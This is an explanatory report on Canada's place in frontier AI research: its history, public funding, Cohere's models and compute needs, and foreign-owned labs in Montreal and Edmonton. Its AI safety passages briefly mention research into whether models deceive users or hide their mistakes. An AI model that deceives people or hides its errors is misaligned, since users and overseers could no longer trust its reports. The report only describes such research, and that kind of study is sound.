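# Canada's position in frontier AI research: where the work is done, who leaves for American labs, and what influence on AI safety remains

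## How Canada became a centre of AI research

Canada is one of the countries where modern artificial intelligence (AI) took shape. Between the late 1980s and the mid-2010s, researchers at universities in Toronto, Montreal and Edmonton developed several of the methods that today's AI systems depend on, and they taught many of the people who now lead the field. A good number of those Canadian-trained researchers work for the companies that build the most capable systems, which are mostly headquartered in the United States. Since 2017 the federal government has paid to keep AI researchers in the country, and more recently it has also sought to influence how safe AI systems are. It is not obvious how much that influence depends on keeping researchers in Canada.

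### The basic terms

A neural network is a computer program built from simple units, loosely modelled on brain cells and arranged in layers. *Artificial Intelligence and the Vector Institute*, a set of lecture slides by the Toronto computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, gives the standard description of a unit. Each unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight and adds the results. If the total is positive, the unit passes it to the next layer; otherwise it passes on zero. For example, with inputs of 2 and 3 and weights of 1 and −0.5, the unit passes on 0.5. What the network can do depends on its weights. A network with many layers is called a deep network, and getting such networks to work is called deep learning.

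Training means finding good weights. One method is to change a single weight slightly, keep the change if the network does better on a set of examples, and go on to the next weight. Hinton describes this method as inefficient, and with millions of weights it is unworkable. The practical method, backpropagation, starts from the gap between the network's output and the right answer, then works backwards through the layers to calculate how changing each weight would affect that gap. All the weights then shift slightly, and the cycle repeats over thousands to trillions of examples to produce a trained model, according to *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* in the newsletter Understanding AI. So much arithmetic requires compute, meaning the specialised chips, and the time on them, needed to train and run a model.

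Reinforcement learning trains a system with rewards instead of the right answers used in ordinary training. The system tries actions, receives a number rating how well it is doing, and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can over the long run. It need not know beforehand how its surroundings work. *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, from the Alberta research funder iCORE, gives the example of a lift controller that adapts to a busy new tenant on the sixth floor without anyone reprogramming it. Deep learning and reinforcement learning are now usually used together. ACM (2025), the computing society that gives the Turing Award, cites the chatbot ChatGPT, which was trained in two phases, the second using reinforcement learning from people's feedback.

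AI safety work aims to keep capable AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes looking for ways to keep systems under human control, testing models for dangerous abilities before release, and writing laws that require companies to run such tests. When Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024, he called for more of this work at the press conference. In the University of Toronto's *In his words*, he argues that many of the best young researchers should work on safety and that governments should force large companies to supply the computing facilities. His proposal requires both talented researchers and a government with some power over the companies that own the chips.

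### CIFAR and the lean years

The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which funds long-term research with public and private money, opened a programme on AI and robotics in 1983. Hinton joined it in 1987, when he moved from the United States to the University of Toronto. In *Reach 2025* (Do, 2025), he says that the offer of a CIFAR fellowship was part of the reason he came. According to the magazine *Toronto Life*, he also came because he was uneasy that the Department of Defense paid for most American AI research.

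Neural networks went out of fashion around 1970 and again in the 1990s. The second time there was good reason, because other methods worked as well or better on the small data sets of the time, as Hinton himself says in *Apple and Its Rivals Bet Their Futures on These Men’s Dreams*, a 2018 oral history in Bloomberg Businessweek. But the disfavour became almost a reflex. Hemmadi (2023) reports in *Rogue to vogue* that when Hugo Larochelle was a doctoral student in Montreal, a reviewer of his first deep learning paper said, roughly, that the ideas were interesting, "but it's using neural networks, so no thank you."

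In 2004 CIFAR committed C$2.5 million over five years to Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception, a programme that Hinton had proposed. The funding was small for computer science, and its main effect was to connect researchers who had few colleagues in the field at their own universities. The members included Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Yann LeCun of New York University, who had spent a year in Hinton's laboratory in the 1980s. Each year, before a conference in Vancouver, they met privately to discuss unpublished ideas. Hinton recalls in the University of Toronto's *A.M. Turing Award, the 'Nobel Prize of computing,' given to Hinton* that the group was small enough that nobody wasted time on basics. The programme also ran a summer school for students. *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (Sandusky, 2024) reports 28 participants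 at the first one, in 2005, and more than 2,700 alumni since.

Most of the testimony to CIFAR's importance comes from CIFAR or people it supported, which is a reason to discount it somewhat. Hinton also gives much of the credit to NSERC, the federal council that funds university science. Priority is disputed too. The German researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber told Bloomberg Businessweek that the Canadians were using his side's algorithms and that one of his students had published an idea four years before Bengio did, which Bengio denies. Even so, a Canadian funder paid for neural-network research during a decade when few funders anywhere wanted to, and an unusual number of the people who believed in the approach were working in Canada when it began to succeed.

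### Toronto, Montreal and Edmonton

Hinton sometimes recruited informally. In 2005 he ran into Ruslan Salakhutdinov, a former student who had taken a job at a Toronto bank, and invited him up to the office to see a way of training a deep network one layer at a time, which worked around the slow computers of the day. Salakhutdinov left banking to do a doctorate. Ilya Sutskever, who later co-founded OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, also worked in Hinton's laboratory. By 2009 two of Hinton's students had a speech recogniser that, after only months of work, slightly outperformed the existing thirty-year-old technology.

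In 1985 Bengio was studying at McGill University, where he was taught the older, symbolic kind of AI, in which programmers write the rules by hand. He was able to work on neural networks instead because a government scholarship let him choose his topic and cost his supervisor nothing. Around 2000 he was explaining neural networks to an audience of about a dozen at the Université de Montréal. His group's best-known contribution came in a 2014 paper on machine translation that he wrote with Dzmitry Bahdanau and Kyunghyun Cho. *Canada's foundational role in generative AI* (Sandusky, 2023) describes their method as a way for a network to pick out the words in a sentence that mattered most for the translation. Google researchers, including a young Canadian intern named Aidan Gomez, built on that line of work in 2017 when they designed the transformer, the type of network behind ChatGPT and its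 rivals.

Edmonton's school began when the University of Alberta hired Richard Sutton from the United States. He and Andrew Barto had developed the foundations of reinforcement learning in Massachusetts and written its standard textbook. Sutton worked at AT&T's laboratory in New Jersey until 2002 and took up his chair at Alberta in August 2003. iCORE contributed C$600,000 a year to the chair for five years, and the university added C$2.7 million. Through iCORE, the province was therefore spending more each year on one professor's group than CIFAR would spend on its entire neural-network programme. The plan provided for ten graduate students, two postdoctoral fellows and two programmers. Provincial support continued after the first five years, and Amii, the Edmonton institute that grew up around this work, puts the province's total support for Sutton's chair at C$8.8 million up to 2018.

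David Silver was one of Sutton's doctoral students, as the University of Alberta notes in *U of A computing science professor & Amii fellow wins ‘Nobel Prize’*. Silver later led the work on AlphaGo at DeepMind, a Google-owned company in London. The program beat the best human players of the board game Go in 2016 and 2017.

### The 2012 ImageNet result

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million labelled photographs. From 2010 to 2017 its organisers held a yearly contest on part of it, with about 1.2 million training pictures in 1,000 categories. They explain the scoring in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). A photograph labelled "strawberry" may also show an apple, so each program could make five guesses per picture and was wrong only if none matched the label. The share of pictures a program got wrong is its top-5 error.

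The winning scores below come from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), except the 2011 score, which comes from *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019).

| Year | Winning entry | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | No deep network entered | 28.2% |
| 2011 | No deep network entered | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet (University of Toronto) | 16.4% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
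| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

Hinton and two of his students, Sutskever and Alex Krizhevsky, built AlexNet, which is named after Krizhevsky. It was the only deep network in the 2012 ImageNet contest, and it finished about ten percentage points ahead of the runner-up. Two years later, nearly every entrant used deep learning. The 2015 winner made fewer errors than a trained person, who gets about 5 per cent of the pictures wrong.

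The ideas behind AlexNet were mostly old. Backpropagation dated from the 1980s, and AlexNet was a convolutional network, the type LeCun had used at Bell Labs in New Jersey to read handwriting. Hinton describes the winning entry as LeCun's networks "with a few extra tricks". The new element was its scale. It had 60 million weights and was trained on graphics chips with far more pictures than earlier researchers had. The contest settled an argument about method in favour of the Canadians and their allies. It also showed that the method improved with more data and compute, which large companies could buy and universities could not. Google bought the three men's small company within six months.

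### The 2017 strategy

By 2016 technology companies were hiring deep-learning researchers as fast as universities could train them. Hinton quotes press reports in his slides of pay between US$300,000 and US$500,000 for new PhDs. That year he and others advised CIFAR and the federal government on a response, and the March 2017 federal budget provided C$125 million for the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy, led by CIFAR. Sandusky calls it the world's first national AI strategy.

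Fear of losing researchers was part of the motive for Canada's AI strategy from the start. The OECD's *Pan-Canadian AI Strategy* records the government's reasoning that Canadian talent was in demand around the world, but that the activity "needs to remain in Canada" if the country was to benefit. According to The Logic's *CIFAR expands AI research chairs, announces new research programs*, C$86.5 million, more than two-thirds of the total budget, was for the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, posts meant to bring leading researchers to Canadian universities or keep them there. The government has since renewed the chairs. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy* lists chairs, institutes and national research programmes under the first phase, and dedicated computing for AI researchers, at C$40 million, only under the second, which began in 2021.

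The strategy also supported three national AI institutes: Mila in Montreal, the Vector Institute in Toronto and Amii in Edmonton. CIFAR's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy* calls all three newly established, which is true mainly of Vector, since Mila had grown out of Bengio's group and Amii had received provincial money since 2002. Vector opened on 30 March 2017, and Department of Finance Canada marked the opening in *Growing Canada's Advantage in Artificial Intelligence* (2017). Hinton's slides put its backing at about C$40 million from the federal government, C$70 million from Ontario and C$80 million from industry. The first goal listed in the slides is to keep Toronto at the forefront of basic research, with "stop the brain drain" in brackets after it. The industrial donors included Google and Uber, which were among the companies competing for the same graduates. According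 to Toronto Life's *The Godfather of AI Is a Torontonian*, Vector took foreign money only from companies that agreed to open premises in Canada.

In June 2026 the Prime Minister launched a successor strategy, AI for All (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). It aims to raise the share of businesses using AI from about 12 to 60 per cent by 2034, and promises a public supercomputer and a larger role for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. The full text, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, says Canada helped invent modern AI but concedes that others capture too much Canadian innovation and scale it up elsewhere.

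After the speech-recognition result of 2009, Hinton offered the new method to Research in Motion, the Ontario company that made the BlackBerry, along with a student, Navdeep Jaitly, who would spend a summer showing its engineers how to use it. The company declined, as Hemmadi (2023) recounts in *Canada helped lay the foundations for today’s AI boom*. Jaitly went to Google, which built the technology into its Android phones. Hinton thinks there might still be BlackBerrys if the company had accepted, and he may be right, though phone companies fail for many reasons. Jaitly had wanted to stay, and Canadian money had funded the research. Training the people who made a field does not ensure that they will do their later work in the country that taught them, or that its government will have any influence over what they build. The remaining questions are how much of that work and influence Canada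 still has, and whether losing the work means losing the influence.

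## What frontier AI research is, and whether any of it is done in Canada

In 2012, Hinton and his two students built AlexNet, the best image-recognition program in the world at the time. Their small university group also wrote the paper that everyone else in the field read, and could study the program as closely as it liked. Each of these three activities could be called frontier research, but today they mostly happen in different places, because building the best models takes far more compute than universities own. Whether Canada does frontier research therefore depends on which one is meant.

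In the strictest sense, frontier research means training frontier models, which are among the most capable in the world at a given time. A frontier lab is an organisation that trains such models itself. A lab that releases a better model every year still falls behind the frontier if its rivals improve faster.

The phrase can also mean publishing the ideas that other researchers build on. The 2014 translation paper by Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio was frontier work in this sense, even if another group had a better translation system that year. Many people who never train a large model study the most capable ones, and much AI safety work is of this kind. These researchers test finished models for dangerous abilities, look for conditions under which the models deceive users, or try to trace the calculations inside them.

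Canada's claim to frontier AI research is strongest on ideas, but most of the evidence is old. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's national strategy of June 2026, AI for All, cites Hinton, Bengio and Sutton, whose best-known work dates from the 1980s to the mid-2010s. The department says this strength continues in the universities and national AI institutes. That may well be true, but it is a separate claim and harder to check, because influence takes years to show. The 2014 paper, for example, looked like a contribution to machine translation until Google's researchers designed the transformer three years later.

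Canada's share of the credit for an idea also depends on how it is counted. Aidan Gomez, a Canadian, was an intern at Google when he helped design the transformer, so Canada gets some of the credit if ideas are counted by nationality but almost none if they are counted by employer.

### Cohere

The government makes a bolder claim about building models in *AI for All*, which twice describes Canada as home to "one of only a handful of frontier model companies in the world", meaning Cohere. According to BetaKit's *Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst wants to build more Canadian, less Silicon Valley-centric AI*, Frosst calls Cohere the only foundation model company in Canada. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that its maker or customers can adapt to many tasks.

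Gomez, Frosst and Ivan Zhang, all former computer science students at the University of Toronto, founded Cohere in Toronto in 2019. Frosst had worked for Hinton at Google. Cohere sells to businesses and governments, and its main selling point is that a bank or a ministry can control where its sensitive data is stored and who can access it. The industry calls this "sovereign AI". Gomez argues for it on the grounds that democracies should stop renting critical AI from a handful of foreign providers (Fortune, 2026).

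For most of its life Cohere chose to build smaller models and customise them for particular businesses, rather than try to build the most capable model in the world. In BetaKit's *Academically disingenuous*, Frosst explains that two of the company's 2025 models could fit on two graphics chips, which suited customers who could not afford more.

Cohere released its best general model, Command A+, on 20 May 2026. The model has 218 billion weights but uses 25 billion of them at each step, which makes it cheaper to run. Cohere lists support for 48 languages, including all the official languages of the European Union. VentureBeat reports large gains over the previous generation. On one test of coding by AI agents (programs that carry out a task over many steps), the score rose from 3 to 25 per cent. The model still trailed the latest Chinese open models on such work. Cohere also offers North Mini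 Code, a coding model of about 30 billion weights that needs little hardware.

In October 2026, Cohere announced a funding round of up to C$7 billion, which it calls the largest private financing by a Canadian technology company. Dina (2026) reports in *Frontier fatalism* that the round would value the company at C$35.7 billion and that Schwarz Group, a German retailer, leads it with US$600 million. Other investors include Bell's investment arm and the American chipmaker Nvidia. By then, Cohere had 300 customers, twenty times as many as a year before, and its recurring revenue had grown by more than 165 per cent.

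The federal government agreed to buy up to C$1.6 billion of shares. At the announced valuation that is about 4.5 per cent of the company, so Ottawa would be a minority owner with limited power as a shareholder. It does have conditions attached to the money, which it will pay in stages. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026) lists them:

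- at least 1,000 new technical jobs in Canada by 2030
- at least C$1.7 billion for additional computing infrastructure in Canada by 2030
- continued Canadian incorporation and a Canadian headquarters
- research partnerships in Canada, with openings for students and recent graduates
- continued work with the Canadian AI Safety Institute

Cohere is also merging with a German AI company, Aleph Alpha. The two signed terms in September 2026, subject to regulators' approval. The merged company would keep the Cohere name, employ more than 1,000 people and have headquarters in both Toronto and Berlin (Riehl, 2026, *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*). A source told BetaKit that Cohere, the larger firm, is in fact buying Aleph Alpha. By 29 October the deal was in its "final steps" (McLauchlan, 2026, *Canada to invest $1.6 billion in AI firm Cohere*).

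### How Cohere's best model compares

Artificial Analysis, a firm that independently tests AI models, combines nine tests into an Intelligence Index. The version it introduced on 27 October (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives equal weight to four areas: office work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. The tests are hard. In one, a model must change the code of a real software project, and it gets credit only if the project's maintainers would accept the change.

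| Model | Developer | Country | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | United States | above 62 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | United States | about 62 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | United States | 60 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | China | 46 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | China | 32 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | China | 32 |
| Command A+ | Cohere | Canada | 6 |

The American scores come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in mid-November. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62, up from its predecessor's 57, and ranks second to Claude Fable 5.2. The Chinese scores date from late October. The three Chinese models are the best open-weight models, meaning those whose weights anyone can download, although Moonshot had not yet released Kimi's.

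Command A+'s score of 6 is well below the median of 23 that Artificial Analysis' *Command A+* page gives for open-weight models of similar size. When the model came out in May, it scored 37, level with Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from the American lab Anthropic, as Artificial Analysis' *Cohere launches open weights model Command A+* (2026) records. Artificial Analysis has since replaced easier tests with harder ones, which presumably explains the same model's lower score. Command A+ is now far behind the leaders.

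The index arguably does not measure what Cohere sells, since none of its nine tests covers translation between dozens of languages or whether a hospital can run the model on its own machines. Command A+ is also half a year older than the models at the top of the table. In May it ranked first on one measure, how often a model declines to answer instead of guessing wrong. It declined on 86 per cent of the questions it did not answer correctly.

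A bank might value that restraint highly, but ranking first for not guessing doesn't mean a model knows much. A model that declined every question would get a perfect mark on this measure, and Command A+ answered only 9 per cent of the questions correctly.

So the government's claim was wrong as a description of Cohere's models in 2026. The mistake is understandable, because Cohere trains its own large models, which few companies do. Elsewhere in the same strategy, the department accurately counts "a foundation model firm" among Canada's assets. Riehl calls Cohere and the French company Mistral the only leading AI labs outside the United States and China. But those two countries hold 90 per cent of the world's computing power, according to Epoch AI figures cited by Fortune, so a company can be a leading lab elsewhere and still be far from the frontier.

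The claim might also be a forecast. Telecompaper's *Cohere raises CAD 7 bln from Canadian govt, Schwarz, BCE* reports that Cohere expects the new money to support its ambition to build frontier models, a clear change from its earlier strategy. If so, the government in June presented as fact an ambition that it agreed to help fund in October. How realistic that ambition is depends largely on compute.

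### What a frontier training run takes

The leading labs do not publish how much compute went into their newest models, so any estimate must rely on round assumptions. Suppose a training run takes 10²⁷ arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 27 zeros). A high-end AI chip can do about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at its rated maximum. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, so a reasonable assumption is 40 per cent of that maximum, or 10¹⁵ useful operations a second per chip.

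Dividing the first number by the last gives 10¹² chip-seconds, or about 280 million chip-hours. To finish in 100 days, a lab would need about 116,000 chips working together. If each chip draws 2 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers and cooling, the cluster needs about 230 megawatts (MW).

At a rent of US$4 per chip-hour, the run costs about US$1.1 billion, or C$1.6 billion, which is also the most the government will put into Cohere. A lab that bought the chips instead would pay about C$8 billion, assuming US$50,000 per chip with servers and networking, but it would keep the chips afterwards.

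These figures could easily be off by a factor of three in either direction, and the chips, power and money all scale with the number of operations. The figures also leave out salaries, data, failed runs and the many smaller experiments that come before a big one, so a lab needs more money than a single run costs to do frontier training.

Canada's government says in AI for All that it is investing more than C$2 billion in Canadian AI compute. It is also finalising partnerships for large data centres, each able to grow to at least 100 MW, and the partners have proposed a total of 850 MW by 2030.

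| Canadian resource | Chips it could buy or power | Days to finish one run |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere's C$1.7 billion commitment, by 2030 | 24,000 | 480 |
| Federal compute funding of C$2 billion | 29,000 | 400 |
| One 100 MW data centre | 50,000 | 230 |
| All 850 MW of proposed partner capacity | 425,000 | 27 |

The two rows about money overstate Canada's position because they are calculated as if every dollar went on chips for a single cluster. Ottawa is spreading its C$2 billion over several programmes, which also support commercial data centres. Even if it all went on chips, the money would buy about a quarter of those that one lab needs for one 100-day run. The 850 MW looks much better, since on paper it could power three such runs at once with some capacity to spare.

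### Why megawatts are not compute for researchers

A data centre's megawatt figure describes how much electricity it can draw, and the chips have to be bought separately. On the same assumptions, the chips for 850 MW would cost about C$30 billion, fifteen times the federal commitment. The government expects private investors to provide most of that money, and they will want paying customers.

Those customers will mostly want chips to run finished models rather than train new ones. The government intends the data centres for a "broad spectrum of Canadian clients", which could include banks, hospitals and its own departments. Chips they are using are not available to doctoral students. The capacity will probably also be spread across several sites. Training one model across distant sites is possible, but the chips have to exchange data constantly, so distance slows the training.

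Most of the compute in Canada will not be under Canadian control either. The department cites an estimate that commercial users in Canada will need 5.5 gigawatts of AI compute by 2030, more than six times the proposed 850 MW. It expects the large cloud companies to supply much of this, for both foreign and domestic customers. A data centre in Quebec could therefore count towards Canada's capacity even if it were used entirely by an American lab and unavailable to researchers at Mila.

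The part of the plan meant for researchers is a public supercomputer, due by 2031, which they will share with small and medium-sized companies. The strategy also raises the number of Canada CIFAR AI Chairs from 130 to nearly 200. If the government spent the whole C$2 billion on the supercomputer and bought 29,000 chips, and only those professors used it, in equal shares, each would have about 145 chips and would need some 220 years to complete the training run described above. The machine would not be divided that way, but no plausible allocation would give a university group enough computing power to train a frontier model.

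A group with 145 chips can still run open-weight models far larger than Cohere's two-chip ones, retrain them on new data and try out new methods on small networks. Public compute on the planned scale could therefore considerably help Canadian researchers develop ideas and study existing models, though it would not turn any of their groups into a frontier lab. It is less clear whether this would be enough to keep them in Canada, because lack of compute is one of the reasons researchers give for leaving.

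### A university group, LawZero and Cohere

To find out whether AI models hide their mistakes from users, a university group in Edmonton could pay for online access to Claude Fable 5.2, give it thousands of tasks and publish the results. This would be frontier research in the sense of studying the most capable models, and the group could do all of it in Canada on an ordinary research grant.

If the group wants to know why the model hides its mistakes, it has to look inside the network, which requires the weights. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not release the weights of their best models. In late October the best models with released weights scored 32 on the Intelligence Index, while the leading model scored 58 and Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model, scored 36. Some kinds of bad behaviour may appear only in more capable models, and an outside group could not examine their causes.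 A company can also change or withdraw a model halfway through a study.

LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025 to develop AI that is safe by design, is harder to classify. It can invent a new way of building AI, and show that it works on a small scale, without a frontier model. If other researchers adopt the method, LawZero will have contributed ideas to frontier research. But methods that work on small models sometimes fail on large ones. To show that its method works on the most capable models, LawZero would need either a billion dollars' worth of compute or a frontier lab willing to try it. Its influence on the frontier therefore depends partly on persuading these companies, which are mostly American.

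Cohere builds models, but their current scores are too low for it to count as a frontier lab. Its research arm, Cohere Labs, publishes papers and has built the Aya models, which cover more than 70 languages. Larger companies have less commercial reason to serve many of these languages. If Cohere makes a lasting contribution to the field in the next few years, it may well be through this multilingual work.

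The company could still become a frontier lab. If it spent the full C$7 billion on renting compute, it could do about four runs of the size estimated above. Its competitors can afford such runs repeatedly and have a long lead. If its next large model scored close to the leading ones, that would be better evidence that it is a frontier lab than any government description.

Even then, it would be unclear whether the work was Canadian. After the merger, Aleph Alpha's co-founder Samuel Weinbach is to become Cohere's chief research officer, and the German company's Heidelberg office will become a research centre. Ottawa's published conditions cover jobs, computing, incorporation and the headquarters, but they don't require Cohere to train its most capable models in Canada.

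## Laboratories in Canada with owners abroad

Researchers at Google's Montreal office live in Canada and work for a company in California. Conversely, if Cohere trained its best model in Heidelberg after the merger, a company incorporated in Canada would own the model, but few of the people who made it might ever have worked in Canada. Whether either counts as Canadian research depends on whether "Canadian" refers to where the researchers work, who employs them, who owns the results, or who decides what they study and whether the office stays open.

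For a university laboratory in the 1990s, the answer to all of these questions was roughly "Canada". The answers differ for a foreign-owned lab, a research office in Canada whose parent company is based elsewhere. They can also differ without a foreign office.

| Case | Place of work | Employer | Owner of the results | Who decides its future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's Edmonton office, 2017–2023 | Edmonton | DeepMind, and for its leaders also the University of Alberta | Google, apart from what the staff published | DeepMind and Google, in London and California |
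| Facebook's Montreal laboratory in 2017 | Montreal | Facebook, and for its head also McGill University | Facebook, apart from what the staff published | Facebook, in California |
| An Edmonton engineer at Ai2, a Seattle non-profit | Edmonton | Ai2 | Ai2, apart from what it publishes | Ai2, in Seattle |
| A Montreal professor who uses an American company's model | Montreal | A Canadian university | The professor or the university | The professor, as long as the company offers the model |

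Ownership of results is the hardest of these to determine. Employment contracts usually give a company the patents on what its staff invent at work. When a professor at a national AI institute also works for a foreign-owned lab, the owner of an idea therefore depends on which job it came from, and that may be open to dispute. Counting patents by owner would also miss many of the field's best ideas, because researchers publish them for anyone to use. OpenAI, for example, built ChatGPT on the transformer, which Google had published.

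### Google, Microsoft and Facebook in Montreal

Google set up an AI research group in its Montreal office in November 2016, as Vanian reports in *Google Adds More Brainpower to Artificial Intelligence Research Unit in Canada* (2016). The group belonged to Google Brain, a research division run from Mountain View, California. Google hired Hugo Larochelle, who had done his doctorate in Montreal, to lead it. The company also promised $4.5 million over three years to Mila, partly for Bengio's projects.

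In January 2017, Microsoft (2017) announced that it was buying Maluuba, a Montreal company that used deep learning and reinforcement learning to build systems that answer questions and make decisions. Bengio took an advisory role. Days later, Microsoft's president appeared with the federal innovation minister and the premier of Quebec to announce that the company would double the laboratory's size within two years. McGill University's *A boost for artificial-intelligence research in Montreal* (2017) adds that Microsoft gave the university $1 million. The politicians' celebration of a Canadian company's sale to a foreign one makes sense if they cared mainly about where the researchers would work.

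Facebook followed in September 2017 with a laboratory in Montreal, its fourth for AI. It already had about 105 AI researchers and engineers in California, New York and Paris. Joelle Pineau, a computer scientist at McGill, led the Montreal laboratory and kept her university post. The company could recruit from the city's researchers and graduate students (Vanian, 2017, *Facebook’s Artificial Intelligence Is Spreading to This City*). LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI, spoke of "a quickly growing pipeline in talent being trained in Canada".

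### DeepMind in Edmonton

DeepMind announced its Edmonton office, its first research laboratory outside Britain, in July 2017. The company already had close ties to the University of Alberta. Sutton had been DeepMind's first adviser, in 2010, and nearly a dozen of the university's graduates worked for the company, according to DeepMind. It had also been funding some of the university's doctoral students.

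Sutton led the office with two other Alberta professors, Michael Bowling and Patrick Pilarski. All three kept their professorships and continued teaching. Adam White returned to Canada to join them. The other six founding members had worked on DeepStack, a program that plays Texas hold 'em poker better than most professionals. DeepMind said it hoped to attract more researchers to Edmonton and help keep them there.

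DeepMind's Edmonton office grew from 10 people to 27, Hemmadi reports in *What rose from the ashes of DeepMind Alberta* (2025). One group worked under Sutton on the fundamentals of reinforcement learning, and another worked under Bowling on systems that could master more kinds of games. Projects that needed enormous compute stayed in London. The Edmonton staff still had more compute than they'd had at universities, worked with experienced colleagues, and didn't have to write grant applications.

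Some of the staff at DeepMind's Edmonton office would otherwise have lived elsewhere. Finbarr Timbers, who grew up in Edmonton, was applying for jobs in Silicon Valley when the office opened and became one of its first research engineers. Brian Tanner, who had turned down DeepMind's London office in 2012, sold the fire-safety company he was running in Winnipeg and moved back to Edmonton. Sutton told The Logic in 2021 that the DeepMind office was one of the things that made him want to stay in Alberta (Snyder, 2023, *Alphabet closure of DeepMind Alberta marks setback for province’s AI sector*).

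OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google rushed to respond. Many of the Edmonton researchers doubted that large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, did more than repeat their training data. Tanner nevertheless drafted a proposal to study how much reinforcement learning could improve these models, but he never got to carry it out.

In January 2023 Google said it would cut about 12,000 jobs, and DeepMind decided to close its Edmonton office. Alex Kearney, a research scientist there, read the first warning on the morning she defended her doctorate and had lost her job by the following Monday. Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s DeepMind Lays Off Some Staff, Closes Canadian Office* (2023) reported that DeepMind offered researchers and engineers places in its other offices but laid off the support staff.

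Google's explanation was that Edmonton was DeepMind's only site outside a Google building and so cost more to run. *Why DeepMind Alberta won’t be part of Google’s AI future* (Snyder and Hemmadi, 2023) suggests another reason, that Google urgently needed products based on language models while Edmonton did long-term basic research. Cam Linke, the head of Amii, also thought this possible but said he was speculating. The two explanations are compatible. The office rented half a floor, an expense that would matter to a company with 186,000 employees only if it already considered the work there dispensable.

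Sutton had not expected DeepMind and its parent company, Alphabet, to close his office. In November 2021, fourteen months before the closure, he said that his work needed a long time horizon and that both companies understood that.

Days after the announcement, Sutton said the closure was "really worse for them than it is for us". In September 2025, almost all the office's former staff were still in Edmonton. Kearney, Tanner and two colleagues founded Artificial Agency, which makes AI tools for game developers, has raised US$16 million and employs 25 people. Adam White and another former DeepMind employee co-founded RL Core Technologies with Martha White, an Alberta professor. The company uses reinforcement learning to run water treatment plants. The two startups together employ more people than the DeepMind office ever did. Other former staff went to Amii, the university or Sony AI, which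 formed a small research hub in Alberta. Timbers works for Ai2.

The people stayed, but many of them changed their work. A company that automates water treatment is not doing frontier research in any of the senses set out earlier, though it may be more useful to Alberta than a group studying the foundations of learning. Sutton's basic research continues at the university, at Amii and at the startup Keen Technologies, without DeepMind's resources. Tanner's abandoned proposal was arguably the bigger loss. The leading labs now use reinforcement learning heavily to improve their language models. The group had rare expertise in the method and a plan to work on what became a central problem at the frontier, but DeepMind shut it down.

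It is also doubtful whether a larger closure would end so well. Edmonton's three leaders had professorships to fall back on, and investors held office hours for about a dozen former staff who were considering founding or joining startups. Several hundred researchers laid off at once might have more trouble finding work in the same city.

### The laboratories that remain

Microsoft still listed its Montreal laboratory in August 2026. The staff work on machine learning, reinforcement learning, and the fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics of AI, a field that overlaps with AI safety. Google kept its Montreal and Toronto offices when it closed the one in Edmonton. DeepMind's Montreal office was still hiring in 2025, when one of Artificial Agency's founders left the company to join it.

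Meta, formerly Facebook, is harder to assess. Pineau ran the Montreal laboratory before heading the company's AI research worldwide, which she did from Montreal until she left in May 2025, according to Fortune (2025). In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 of the several thousand positions in its AI division, including some in FAIR, the research unit to which the Montreal laboratory belonged. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reports that the company spared the small group developing its next generation of models. It is unclear how many of the lost positions were in Montreal.

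Foreign companies are still arriving. *French firm Mistral is hiring in Canada* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that Mistral plans offices in Montreal and Toronto and is recruiting researchers, developers, and engineers to install its models for customers. Its only announced Canadian agreement is a non-binding one with the Quebec government. Mistral's main appeal is that it isn't American, but it would still be a foreign supplier for a Quebec ministry.

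Google has also been moving decisions closer to its headquarters. The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) describes how the company concentrated its AI leadership in Mountain View. DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, took a more strategic role as chairman, and some staff in London left. Google says London remains an important hub. But London was DeepMind's home and had far more influence in the company than Montreal or Toronto, so the Canadian offices are unlikely to keep control of decisions.

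### Canadian companies that changed hands or moved

Element AI was meant to be the Canadian alternative to these laboratories. Bengio and five others founded it in Montreal in October 2016 to sell AI to businesses. It raised US$102 million in 2017 from a group led by American investors. The federal government lent it up to C$5 million in 2018, aiming to create 900 jobs. In 2019, Quebec's public pension manager led a further C$200 million round that included the Quebec government. The company was then reportedly worth US$600 million to US$700 million.

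Element AI sold few products and ran short of money. In November 2020 ServiceNow, a Californian software company, agreed to buy it for US$230 million, and some employees received termination notices within hours. Public investors had backed Element AI with far more money than most Canadian startups receive, but its shortage of cash left it little choice but to accept a foreign offer.

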